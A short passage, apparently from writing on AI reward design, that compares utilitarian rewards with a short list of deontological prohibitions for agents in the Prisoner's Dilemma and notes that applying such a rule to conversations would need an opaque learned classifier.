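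Some principles leave more choices to users than others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the utilitarian reward favours cooperation in every situation, so a learned reward ranked below it would never affect the agent's choice. The deontological rule forbids only defecting against a partner who recently cooperated. It permits both tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, and users could reasonably disagree about which they want. A short list of prohibitions therefore seems a better foundation for a hybrid than a complete moral theory.

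In a conversation or negotiation, however, no action is labelled as defection, so the reward function needs a way to classify whether a message betrays a partner. The classifier would probably be another learned model, so the people affected could read the rule but not see exactly how the system applies it.
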